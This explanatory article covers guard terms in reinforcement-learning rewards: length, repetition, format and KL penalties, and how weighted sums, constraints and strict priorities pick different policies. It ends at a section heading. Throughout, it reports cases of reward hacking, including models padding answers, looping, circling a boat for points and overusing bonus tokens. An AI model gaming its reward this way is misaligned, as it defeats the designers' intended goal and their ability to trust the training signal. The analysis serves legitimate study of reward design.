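# Guard terms in reward functions: penalties for length, repetition and format in reinforcement learning

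## What guard terms are and why they are added

A guard term is an extra criterion in the reward function of a machine-learning system. Designers add one when training produces, or seems likely to produce, useless behaviour that still scores well, such as an answer padded to twice its natural length, a phrase repeated until the output limit cuts it off, or a reply with the right tags and nothing between them. Each guard term only penalizes one such behaviour and does not describe the task itself.

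Guard terms are used in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system makes many attempts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x) for a given input x. Training makes outputs with high rewards more probable. In a language model, x is the prompt and y is the whole response, which the model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

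Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a response, so they train on a stand-in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this stand-in a proxy reward, and uses the term misspecification for cases where the proxy ranks outputs differently from the intended goal. Early in training the mismatch may hardly show, since responses with a high proxy reward tend to be good. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs, where a high proxy reward is no longer a reliable sign of quality. The result is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls. A policy that scores well through behaviour nobody wants is called a degenerate policy.

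The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players see the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. A designer could add penalties for fires and collisions, but the boat might then keep circling, but more safely. OpenAI instead proposed remedies that change the source of the training signal, such as learning from human demonstrations or human feedback.

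### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the response they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, usually assuming that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then train the policy to raise s. The reward model reduces many different human judgements to one number. Wang and colleagues point out that this encourages the policy to exploit surface features that often accompanied approval, such as an authoritative tone or particular formatting.

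A verifiable reward comes from a program, which may compare a final answer with the known one or run tests on generated code. Such a program is hard to fool with pleasing language, but it tests only what its author wrote it to test. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a film quotation and gave a reward whenever it appeared anywhere in the output. A model could earn the full reward for a rambling output that contained the quotation, so they added a length penalty.

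A rubric is a list of written criteria that a second language model, the judge, applies to each output to produce the reward. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used a judge with essentially one criterion: whether a set of how-to instructions contains a failure that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. They found that wordier instructions could score better with the content unchanged. When they trained models on the judge's verdicts without controlling length, outputs grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the length of the reference instructions, and they attributed the score gains largely to padding. When they added a reward for staying near the reference length, the ratio stayed at about 1.0, and three models still gained more than ten points on the benchmark.

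### What a guard does to the training signal

Many current projects train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each prompt the policy samples a group of outputs. Each output's advantage measures how far its reward r lies above or below the group's average:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two right answers to a maths question each get a reward of 1 and two wrong answers each get 0. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Now suppose that one right answer and one wrong answer run far over the desired length, and a penalty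 lowers the reward for both.

| Output | Advantage, task score alone | With a penalty of 0.5 | With a penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.00 | +1.34 | +1.39 |
| Correct, overlong | +1.00 | +0.45 | −0.28 |
| Wrong, short | −1.00 | −0.45 | +0.28 |
| Wrong, overlong | −1.00 | −1.34 | −1.39 |

With the smaller penalty, training still reinforces the long correct answer, but less than half as strongly as before. With the larger penalty, training discourages a correct answer and encourages a wrong one.

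Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight on a length penalty. If all four answers are correct, the task score alone gives each an advantage of zero, so the group provides no learning signal. Subtracting a length penalty w · p changes the advantages to −(p − mean of p) / (standard deviation of p). Because w cancels, a weight of 0.01 affects that group as strongly as a weight of 10. If all four answers are wrong, the same calculation reinforces the shortest one. GRPO variants that only subtract the mean avoid this rescaling. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties under GRPO frequently trigger a collapse in which response length and accuracy suddenly drop together.

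### How a guard comes about

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video clip, using any words it chose. Their accuracy reward groups emotion words by meaning, so extra synonyms don't lower the reward, and each extra word is another chance to match a correct label. The model learned to answer with long lists of emotion words. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks when the model lists more words (n) than the correct answer contains (m). They tried three versions: 1 / (n − m + 1), m / n, and log m / log n. If the correct answer has two words and the model lists eight, the factors are 0.14, 0.25 and 0.33.

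All three versions of the penalty stopped the padding, but the strictest also degraded the reward, so Lian and colleagues preferred the other two. Performance scores fell slightly as the penalty became stricter, from 68.39 with no penalty to 68.05, 67.79 and 67.60. But the researchers took their reward from the task's official metric, so a test on that metric favours padding too. The penalty made answers shorter and more readable, which the metric does not measure.

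Some guard terms are needed because of other terms added to the reward. In *ATLAS*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark steps of visual reasoning with special tokens, each standing for an operation such as drawing a line. They gave a bonus for using these tokens and a penalty for overusing them. When they removed the penalty, the model produced up to 18.7 of the tokens per response, and its score on BLINK, a visual test, fell from 51.3 to 47.0. Removing the length penalty lowered the score by 2.1 points, and removing the format reward lowered it by 1.3. Guo and colleagues interpret the overuse as a way of collecting the bonus. But they describe the bonus as going to any correct answer with at least one such token, so it is unclear why using more would earn a higher reward.

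### The common guards

Four guards turn up again and again in language-model training.

| Guard | Symptom | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding, rambling | −w · max(0, (length − threshold) / buffer) |
| Repetition | Loops | −w · (repeated word sequences / all word sequences), or −w for each repeated action |
| Format | Missing or broken structure | +w if the required structure is present, otherwise 0 |
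| Language | Switching between languages | +w · (words in the target language / all words) |

A length penalty usually starts at a threshold and grows linearly. In *ReSPO* (2026), a correct maths answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the penalty rises from 0 at 4,096 tokens to 1 at the limit of 8,192. A correct answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never above −1, so a short wrong answer cannot outscore a long correct one. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose agents play games and shop online, starts the penalty at half the maximum length and uses a task reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure.

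Cutting text off at a fixed length before scoring it can hide excess length. The search-query rewriter in *CoRe* (2026) learned to append hedging clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance score covered only the text before a fixed cap, so anything beyond the cap did not lower the score. The designers eventually used one penalty for length below the cap and another for reaching it.

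A guard against repetition in text can count repeated sequences of words. In "the cat the cat the cat", three of the five two-word sequences repeat an earlier one, which gives a share of 0.6. For agents that act step by step, the guard checks for repeated actions instead, and its effect depends on where the penalty is applied. In *DeLoop* (2026), an untrained agent looped in 57.3 percent of tasks. A penalty on each looping action reduced this to 15.0 percent, while a single reward for the whole episode reduced it only to 47.3 percent.

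A penalty in the reward also works only if the training samples include the behaviour it penalises. In early runs for *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a model that transcribes documents, a more random sampling setting made runaway outputs rare among the training samples, and repetition outside training did not decrease. Other settings also differed between those runs, so the evidence for a connection is only suggestive. The team also tried making repeated tokens less likely during generation, outside the reward, but this can suppress legitimate repeats, such as the same digit in several table cells.

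Designers usually add a weighted format reward to the task score. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as accuracy plus a weighted format score. The wording of the format check matters. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compared a loose specification with one that required closed tags and an immediate end to the response after the last tag. With the loose specification, the model kept generating garbage after its answer, and length rose while the reward did not. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses no format reward. Its model works in rounds, each starting from the previous round's parsed output, so a malformed output already ends the attempt and forfeits the task reward.

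Language guards are simpler. *Pen-Strategist* (2026), a model for planning security tests, has one that rewards reasoning entirely in English. A much narrower guard, described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), penalises words such as "wait" and "hmm", which signal thinking aloud in answers that should be direct. Near the end of training, maths answers contained an average of 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. Shorter answers account for part of that drop, but the count per thousand characters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.21.

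### A guard that names no symptom

Many training runs also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, π₀. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own outputs. Training then maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where E is an average over prompts and outputs and β sets the strength of the charge. The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r / β). Take two outputs that the starting model finds equally likely, one of which earns one more point of reward. It ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

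Clay and colleagues say this term is meant to prevent reward hacking and the decay of fluent language. Unlike a length or repetition penalty, it doesn't require anyone to foresee the specific symptom, because it heavily penalizes any output that the starting model would almost never produce. However, it penalizes useful changes as much as useless ones of the same size. It is also weak against bad habits that the starting model already has. Repetition loops are a likely example, because a language model that has just repeated a phrase several times tends to assign a high probability to repeating it again.

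The KL term can remain active after training collapses without repairing the collapse. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, an undated blog post, describes a small model that received reward only for responses close to 20 characters long. Within the first hundredth of a pass through the data, it was filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. All eight responses in each group scored the same, so every advantage was zero and only the KL term, with a β of 0.001, still affected training. It reduced the measured drift, but the reward stayed flat.

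### Three ways to attach a guard

Write R for the task reward and G for the amount of unwanted behaviour. A designer can combine them as follows.

- **Weighted sum:** maximise E[R − w · G], with the weight w fixed in advance.
- **Constraint:** maximise E[R] subject to E[G] ≤ d, where d is the amount the designer will tolerate. Training usually replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier λ and updates it as λ ← max(0, λ + η · (E[G] − d)), so that λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when it stays inside. The step size η sets how fast.
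- **Lexicographic ordering:** among the policies that maximise E[R], choose the one with the lowest E[G]. The order can also run the other way, with the guard on top.

The three can select different policies from the same R and G. A strict ordering is awkward to train on because two policies almost never tie exactly on the higher criterion, so the lower one almost never counts. Practitioners use approximations instead. A conditioned reward, R + w · R · B with R equal to 0 or 1, gives a guard bonus B only to outputs that succeed at the task. A veto gives R to outputs that satisfy the guard and 0 to those that violate it.

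These approximations do not always produce the intended order. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies accuracy by a length score, with the stated aim of putting correctness strictly first and length second. Under its formula, however, a correct answer over the length budget scores 0, the same as a wrong one. A weighted sum can come closer to the intended order. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to use tools, weights its four main reward components at 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones, so if every component is either 0 or 1, a higher one always outweighs all the lower ones together. Fractional scores can break that order, and so can the reward's separate length penalty.

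Verma replaced a weighted sum of rewards with a conditioned reward after the sum failed. A search agent earned points for correct answers and for using retrieved text, and lost points for cost, redundant searches and malformed calls. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from about 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma then multiplied the secondary terms by F · σ(F), where F measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. This factor is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one, and Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. The method needs some answers that are at least partly correct, because otherwise the secondary terms are zero and the agent has almost nothing to learn from. The evidence comes from one project's runs, and Verma warns that early evaluations, with about 36 questions per dataset, were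 too small to rank nearby checkpoints.

Designers therefore have to test whether a fixed weight, a limit or an order of priority removes the symptom with the least harm to the task. It is also an open question whether they should be treating the symptom at all. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the penalties added during one creative-writing training run, and the one for excessive length appears at step 25 and again at step 45. When guards return or multiply in this way, the underlying reward may be wrong, and each new guard may make that harder to notice.

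## When weights, constraints and priorities choose different policies

Suppose a designer has to choose between three trained policies. Policy A earns an average task reward of 10, but 10 percent of its outputs are degenerate. Policy B earns 5 with 4 percent degenerate outputs, and policy C earns 4 with none. B looks like the natural compromise, and it wins under some ways of attaching the guard but not others.

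With a weighted sum, a policy's score is its task reward minus w for every percentage point of degenerate outputs.

| Policy | Task reward | Degenerate outputs | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 4% | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| C | 4 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

B is not the best policy at any weight. It beats A only if 5 − 4w > 10 − 10w, which requires a weight above 5/6, and it beats C only if 5 − 4w > 4, which requires a weight below 1/4. A wins at every weight below 0.6 and C at every weight above it. A designer who gradually raises the weight to find a compromise will therefore see the chosen policy's share of degenerate outputs drop from 10 percent directly to zero.

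A limit of 4 percent rules out A. If the designer has to deploy exactly one of the three, B is the best choice. But the designer could mix policies, using A for a random 40 percent of prompts and C for the rest. The mixture produces 4 percent degenerate outputs and earns 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, which is 1.4 more than B at the same rate of degenerate outputs. Because a language model samples its responses, a single model can behave this way by giving each response the probability 0.4 · π_A(y | x) + 0.6 · π_C(y | x).

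No weight makes this mixture score higher than every other policy. At a weight of 0.6, A, C and every mixture of the two score 4. At any other weight, one of the pure policies scores highest.

A strict order of priority leads to different choices again. The designer picks C if the guard comes first and A if the task comes first, because no other policy matches A's task reward.

B loses under a weighted sum because a mixture of its neighbours, A and C, does better. On a graph of reward against the percentage of degenerate outputs, the line from C to A passes through a reward of 6.4 at 4 percent, and B lies below it. If B earned 7, it would lie above the line and win at every weight between 0.5 and 0.75. Designers rarely know the shape of this graph in advance, so they can't conclude from a failed search over weights that no compromise exists.

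### Constraints and multipliers

The standard framework for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy takes actions that move a system between states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step brings a reward, and the policy should maximise the expected total, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The constrained version adds further signals, each with a limit on its expected total. For a language model, the prompt can serve as the state and the whole response as one action, so the problem is again to maximise E[R] subject to E[G] ≤ d.

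The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a charge for breaking it:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ · (E[G] − d)

For a fixed multiplier λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λ · G, since λ · d is a constant. L subtracts a penalty only when a policy exceeds the limit, so for any policy within the limit, L is at least as high as the reward. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward available within the limit. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes this bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the amount, if any, by which the lowest bound exceeds the best reward within the limit.

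In the example, with a limit of 4, L is 10 − 6λ for A, 5 for B and 4 + 4λ for C. The highest of the three values is smallest at λ = 0.6, where L is 6.4 for both A and C. The best mixture also earns 6.4, so the gap is zero. If the designer cannot mix policies, the best permitted choice is B with 5, and the gap is 1.4.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero under three conditions: the rewards are bounded, some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the designer is free to choose any policy, including random ones. The proof relies on the fact that any two policies can be mixed into a third whose expected totals are weighted averages of theirs. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. In the example, it is 4 + 0.6d for limits up to 10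 percent, and the slope of 0.6 is the multiplier. The theorem offers no guarantee for a limit of zero, which fails Slater's condition because no policy can produce fewer than zero degenerate outputs.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to ε / (1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100. They also warn that many networks used in practice are not flexible enough for this result to apply, because they output only the mean of an action and sometimes its variance.

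An experiment tested the theory on a small grid, where an agent could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one. The constraint required the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. Solving exactly for the best policy at each multiplier eliminated the gap. With a single gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, though the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. When the policy treated each large block of the grid as one state, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful route.

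The result can also fail if the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability could lie anywhere between two bounds. The duality gap is positive when the bounds differ and zero when they coincide.

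### What a zero gap implies for a fixed weight

A zero gap means that, at the right multiplier, the highest value of L equals the best reward within the limit, but training with that multiplier as a fixed weight may still produce a policy that exceeds the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best constrained policies always maximise L at the right multiplier, but other policies can tie with them. At a weight of 0.6, policy A ties with the best mixture while producing two and a half times as many degenerate outputs as the limit allows.

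In one example, an agent monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible in a neutral area between them. From a region, the agent can stay or return to the neutral area, but from the neutral area it has to move into one of the regions. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two available moves at random, which puts it in each place a third of the time. No pair of fixed weights leads to this policy. If the neutral area gives a reward of 1 and both regions give less, the agent returns to the neutral area as often as it can, which is half the time. If one region gives more than the other two places, the agent stays there permanently. If all three give the same reward, every policy earns the same total.

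Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. A problem with a single reward always has a non-random optimal policy, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. If the only solution to the constrained problem is a random policy, any single reward that gives it the top score must give the same score to a non-random policy that isn't a solution.

Updating the multiplier during training resolves the tie only on average. In the A/B/C example, the best policy is A while λ is below 0.6. A exceeds the limit by 6 points, so with a step size of 0.01 the multiplier rises by 0.06 per update. Above 0.6 the best policy is C, which is 4 points under the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.04 per update. The rises and falls balance only if training selects A 40 percent of the time, which is the ideal mixture. But the policy at any single step is either A or C, so a developer who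 deploys the latest version gets either A, with 10 percent degenerate outputs, or C, with a reward of 4, depending on when training stops.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* solves this by training a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and by continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. The policy then keeps switching behaviour, and its long-run averages satisfy the limits. Under ordinary gradient training, the policy also switches, but slowly, because it has to relearn its behaviour each time. In one run of the monitoring task, the multiplier crossed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds, but the agent kept neglecting the region until the policy changed after about 390,000.

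The KL penalty used in language-model training breaks ties between policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that with this penalty each fixed multiplier has exactly one best policy. Suppose the starting model responds in A's way and in C's way equally often. With a KL strength β of 1, a weight of about 0.64 gives A its ideal share of 40 percent. With β at 0.1, the weight needed for that share is about 0.604, but a weight of 0.59 gives A 73 percent and a weight of 0.61 gives it 27 percent. A fixed weight can therefore select the mixture, but when the KL penalty is weak the designer has to find that weight almost exactly.

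Learning the multiplier would avoid this search, but Li and colleagues point out that the usual method of updating the policy and the multiplier together can oscillate, even with the KL penalty. In general, this method guarantees only that the average over training converges, but developers deploy the last version. Li and colleagues propose updates that anticipate the next gradient, and prove that these make the last version converge too. For neural networks, they prove only that it converges to a neighbourhood of the best policy.

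### What a limit on an average permits

All these limits apply to expected values. A limit of 4 percent permits a policy that answers 96 percent of prompts well and repeats one phrase until the cutoff on the rest. Those failures can be concentrated in one group, such as every Thai prompt if Thai makes up 4 percent of the traffic. An average length limit of 1,000 tokens permits nine answers of 500 tokens and one of 5,500.

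A designer can limit the share of outputs over some length instead of the average length. The same mathematics applies, because a probability is the average of a signal that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The limit on the unsafe bridge had this form. But with a simple count, an answer one token over the threshold counts the same as one that never stops. Separate limits for different kinds of prompt prevent the failures from concentrating in one group, but they require learning more multipliers. If even one degenerate output is unacceptable, the designer needs a veto on individual outputs or a strict priority.

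### When one number cannot express a priority

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, ask when a single reward can represent a strict priority. They start from expected utility theory, which studies preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a single numerical utility can represent someone's preferences exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

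- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
- **Continuity:** if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

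Hausner showed in 1954 that without the Continuity axiom, utilities become lists of numbers, which are compared by the first entry where they differ.

Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which assumes one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. This contradicts Continuity, so no single number can represent the preference. Suppose a designer subtracts a million points for each degenerate output. A policy that earns one extra point, but has a one in two million chance of a degenerate output, loses only half a point in expectation. A weighted sum therefore ranks it above a policy with no such risk, while a strict priority ranks it below. A larger penalty only changes how small the chance has to be for this to happen. Under Safety First, the preference can be represented by two numbers, the probability of avoiding the bad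 outcome and the expected utility if it is avoided.

The result covers all possible gambles, so a designer who faces only a few options may not need two numbers. Among A, B and C, any weight above 0.6 selects C, as does the guard-first order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that simpler rewards may suffice in a known, fixed environment, and that few practical objectives may rule out trade-offs. Length is a poor candidate for strict priority, since hardly anyone would give up much accuracy to save one token.

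Weights that rank individual outputs correctly can still rank policies wrongly. ARCHER's two most heavily weighted criteria have weights of 2 and 1. If policy A meets each criterion on 80 percent of outputs, it scores 2 × 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.40. If policy B meets the criterion weighted 2 on 81 percent and the other on 70 percent, it scores 2.32. A strict order over policies would choose B because it meets the higher-priority criterion more often, but training on the weighted sum favours A.

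Strict priorities have one advantage over constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and suitable discounting, some non-random policy is optimal from every starting state under strict priorities. A constrained problem may require randomness, and its best policy may depend on where the system starts. They attribute this difference to constraints violating Independence as well as Continuity. In the A/B/C example, B meets a 4 percent limit and A does not, so B ranks higher. If each is mixed with C, with C used 60 percent of the time, the mixture with A earns 6.4 with 4 percent degenerate outputs, and the mixture with B earns 4.4 with 1.6 percent. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with A ranks higher.

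### Why strict orderings need a tolerance

Because exact ties are rare, a strict ordering can give up a large reward for a trivial gain on the guard. Suppose C produced degenerate outputs at a rate of 0.001 percent, and a fourth policy D earned 1 with none. A guard-first order would pick D to avoid one bad output in 100,000, even though its reward is three quarters lower. Measurement error makes this worse. With 1,000 sampled outputs, an estimate of a 4 percent rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the ordering would often choose between policies with similar rates by chance, regardless of their task rewards.

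Practitioners therefore add a tolerance and treat small differences as ties, but applying the tolerance to pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose two policies tie on the guard if they are within 7 points. A and B then tie, so A beats B on reward. B and C also tie, so B beats C on reward. But A and C are 10 points apart, so C beats A on the guard. Measuring the tolerance from the lowest rate among the available policies avoids the cycle. Only B and C are within 7 points of that rate, and B is chosen because it has the higher reward.

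The first family of algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. In each state, the agent keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best on the first objective, then filters the remaining actions the same way for each later objective in turn. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the method converges to a strictly optimal policy if τ is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions, which designers generally can't know in advance. For any other τ, the long-run shortfall on each of the first two objectives is at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, but no such bound holds for later objectives. With γ at 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the shortfall on each of the first two could be as large as 1.

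Their second family changes the policy directly. It improves the first objective, then improves the second while using multipliers to keep the first within τ of the level already reached. In effect, the algorithm turns the strict order into a series of constraints and finds the limits by training. This helps a designer who wants as few failures as possible but doesn't know how few are achievable.

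Skalse and colleagues compared three of their algorithms, LDQN from the first family and LA2C and LPPO from the second, with three constrained methods. They ran each one ten times in each of three simulated environments. Of the constrained methods, RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO keeps expected reward and cost within chosen ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost. The cost limits were 10, 5 and 1 in the three environments, and VaR_AC had to stay under them with at least 95 percent probability.

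- **CartSafe:** an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost for leaving a safe area. All the methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, followed by RCPO and AproPO. LA2C and LPPO earned less because they reduced the cost further.
- **GridNav:** an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step has a 10 percent chance of moving in a random direction. LDQN was the safest but earned no reward at all. LA2C and LPPO earned the most, with about the same safety as RCPO and VaR_AC.
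- **Intersection:** a car crosses dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, though all of them increased their reward.

The comparison is loose because the methods had different goals. A constrained method only has to keep the cost within its limit, while a lexicographic one keeps reducing it. GridNav shows the drawback of a strict guard, since LDQN avoided unsafe squares but never collected the reward for reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues describe the Intersection result as a graceful failure, in which the agent improves the second objective when the first is too hard. This is a doubtful benefit in a safety guard, since the car reached its destination more often but crashed as much as a random driver.

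### Thresholds that hide progress

Instead of setting a tolerance, a designer can give each objective except the last an absolute threshold, above which further improvement doesn't count. For example, a guard might count as satisfied once degenerate outputs fall to 4 percent, after which only the task reward matters. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the order of the thresholds matters only when no policy can meet them all, because it then determines which ones to give up. Otherwise, the problem is an ordinary constrained one.

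The usual algorithm for such problems, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, checks the threshold at every step and can fail on simple tasks. Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze in which reaching the goal comes first and avoiding penalty squares comes second. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10, the threshold is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. The final move into the goal has a value of 10, and earlier moves have a value of at most 9. Only the final move meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent treats the first objective as unsatisfied, takes the shortest route and ignores the penalties. Without discounting, every move has a value of 10, because the agent could still reach the goal later. Every move then satisfies the first objective, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

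A tolerance relative to the best action has a similar problem if it is the same in every state. An earlier method guarantees the right policy if its tolerances are small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu observe that such tolerances are usually too tight to express what users want.

One proposed method adjusts each training step for a lower objective so that it does not harm the higher ones. In a maze where avoiding penalties came first, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 percent of episodes. In a maze where reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 did. The older algorithm fails on both tasks, but the new method still failed in more than half its runs on the second small maze, so it is far from a dependable way to enforce priorities.

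### A "lexicographic" reward that reverses its priorities

Some projects describe a reward as lexicographic even though its formula doesn't produce that order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter language model to write research proposals. For each proposal, a judge model marks nine criteria as met or missed. The five primary criteria are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, an account of risks, and a sound method. The four secondary criteria are layout, writing, innovation and length. The stated aim is a strict hierarchy in which secondary criteria count only after the primary ones are met.

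In the published formula, if a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of primary and secondary criteria it meets.

| Primary criteria met (of 5) | Secondary criteria met (of 4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The highest possible reward goes to a proposal that fails two primary criteria, and a perfect proposal scores two points lower. If a proposal that meets three primary and four secondary criteria is improved to meet a fourth primary one, its reward falls from 7 to 4, so training on this formula would discourage the improvement.

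The trained model still improved on most of the primary criteria, probably because few outputs reached the case where the order reverses. In the evaluation, which used a different judge from training, its first drafts met an average of about 1.5 of the five primary criteria, compared with 1.1 for the untrained model. Most first drafts therefore fell into the second case, where the reward is a plain count with no priorities. After one round of feedback, the averages rose to 3.2 and 2.7.

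This also weakens *EvoIdeator*'s explanation that the model did poorly on innovation and length because the reward put scientific rigour first. In the second case, meeting the length limit earns the same one point as a sound method. Innovation in first drafts rose with training, from 0.21 to 0.32, while length compliance changed little, from 0.41 to 0.37. After feedback, however, length compliance was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.33 for the untrained one.

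The error may be only in the printed formula, not in the training code. Swapping the two cases would rank every proposal that meets at least four primary criteria above every proposal that meets fewer. To rank proposals strictly by the number of primary criteria met, the designers could give five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary one, since four secondary criteria would then be worth less than one primary criterion.

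## Length penalties in training from human preferences

Responses tend to get longer during RLHF, often without getting better. The usual guard subtracts a fixed penalty for each token from the reward model's score. Researchers have documented this guard more thoroughly than any other in RLHF, starting with models in which length explained much of the improvement from training.

### How much of the gain was length

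Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method older than GRPO. They used three collections of preferences:

- **WebGPT:** long answers to general questions, compared by human raters.
- **Stack:** answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes.
- **RLCD:** conversations in which a language model wrote a good and a bad reply on instruction.

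To separate the effect of length from other improvements, researchers sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If training only made responses longer, rewards within each band would not rise.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
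| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is based on few comparisons, because most trained responses were longer than nearly all of the starting model's. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, but the share was still only 15 percent. Stack may have done better because its answers were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

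The runs in the last row of the table did not use the reward model. Their reward was 1 − |length / L − 1|, where L was a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, so a response half as long as the target earned 0.5. Simulated annotators built from language models rated the resulting policies about as highly as those trained on human or synthetic preferences.

Even if annotators favour long responses, that can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, those for WebGPT averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the KL penalty, the win rate fell to 53 percent.

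### What shortened the responses, and at what cost

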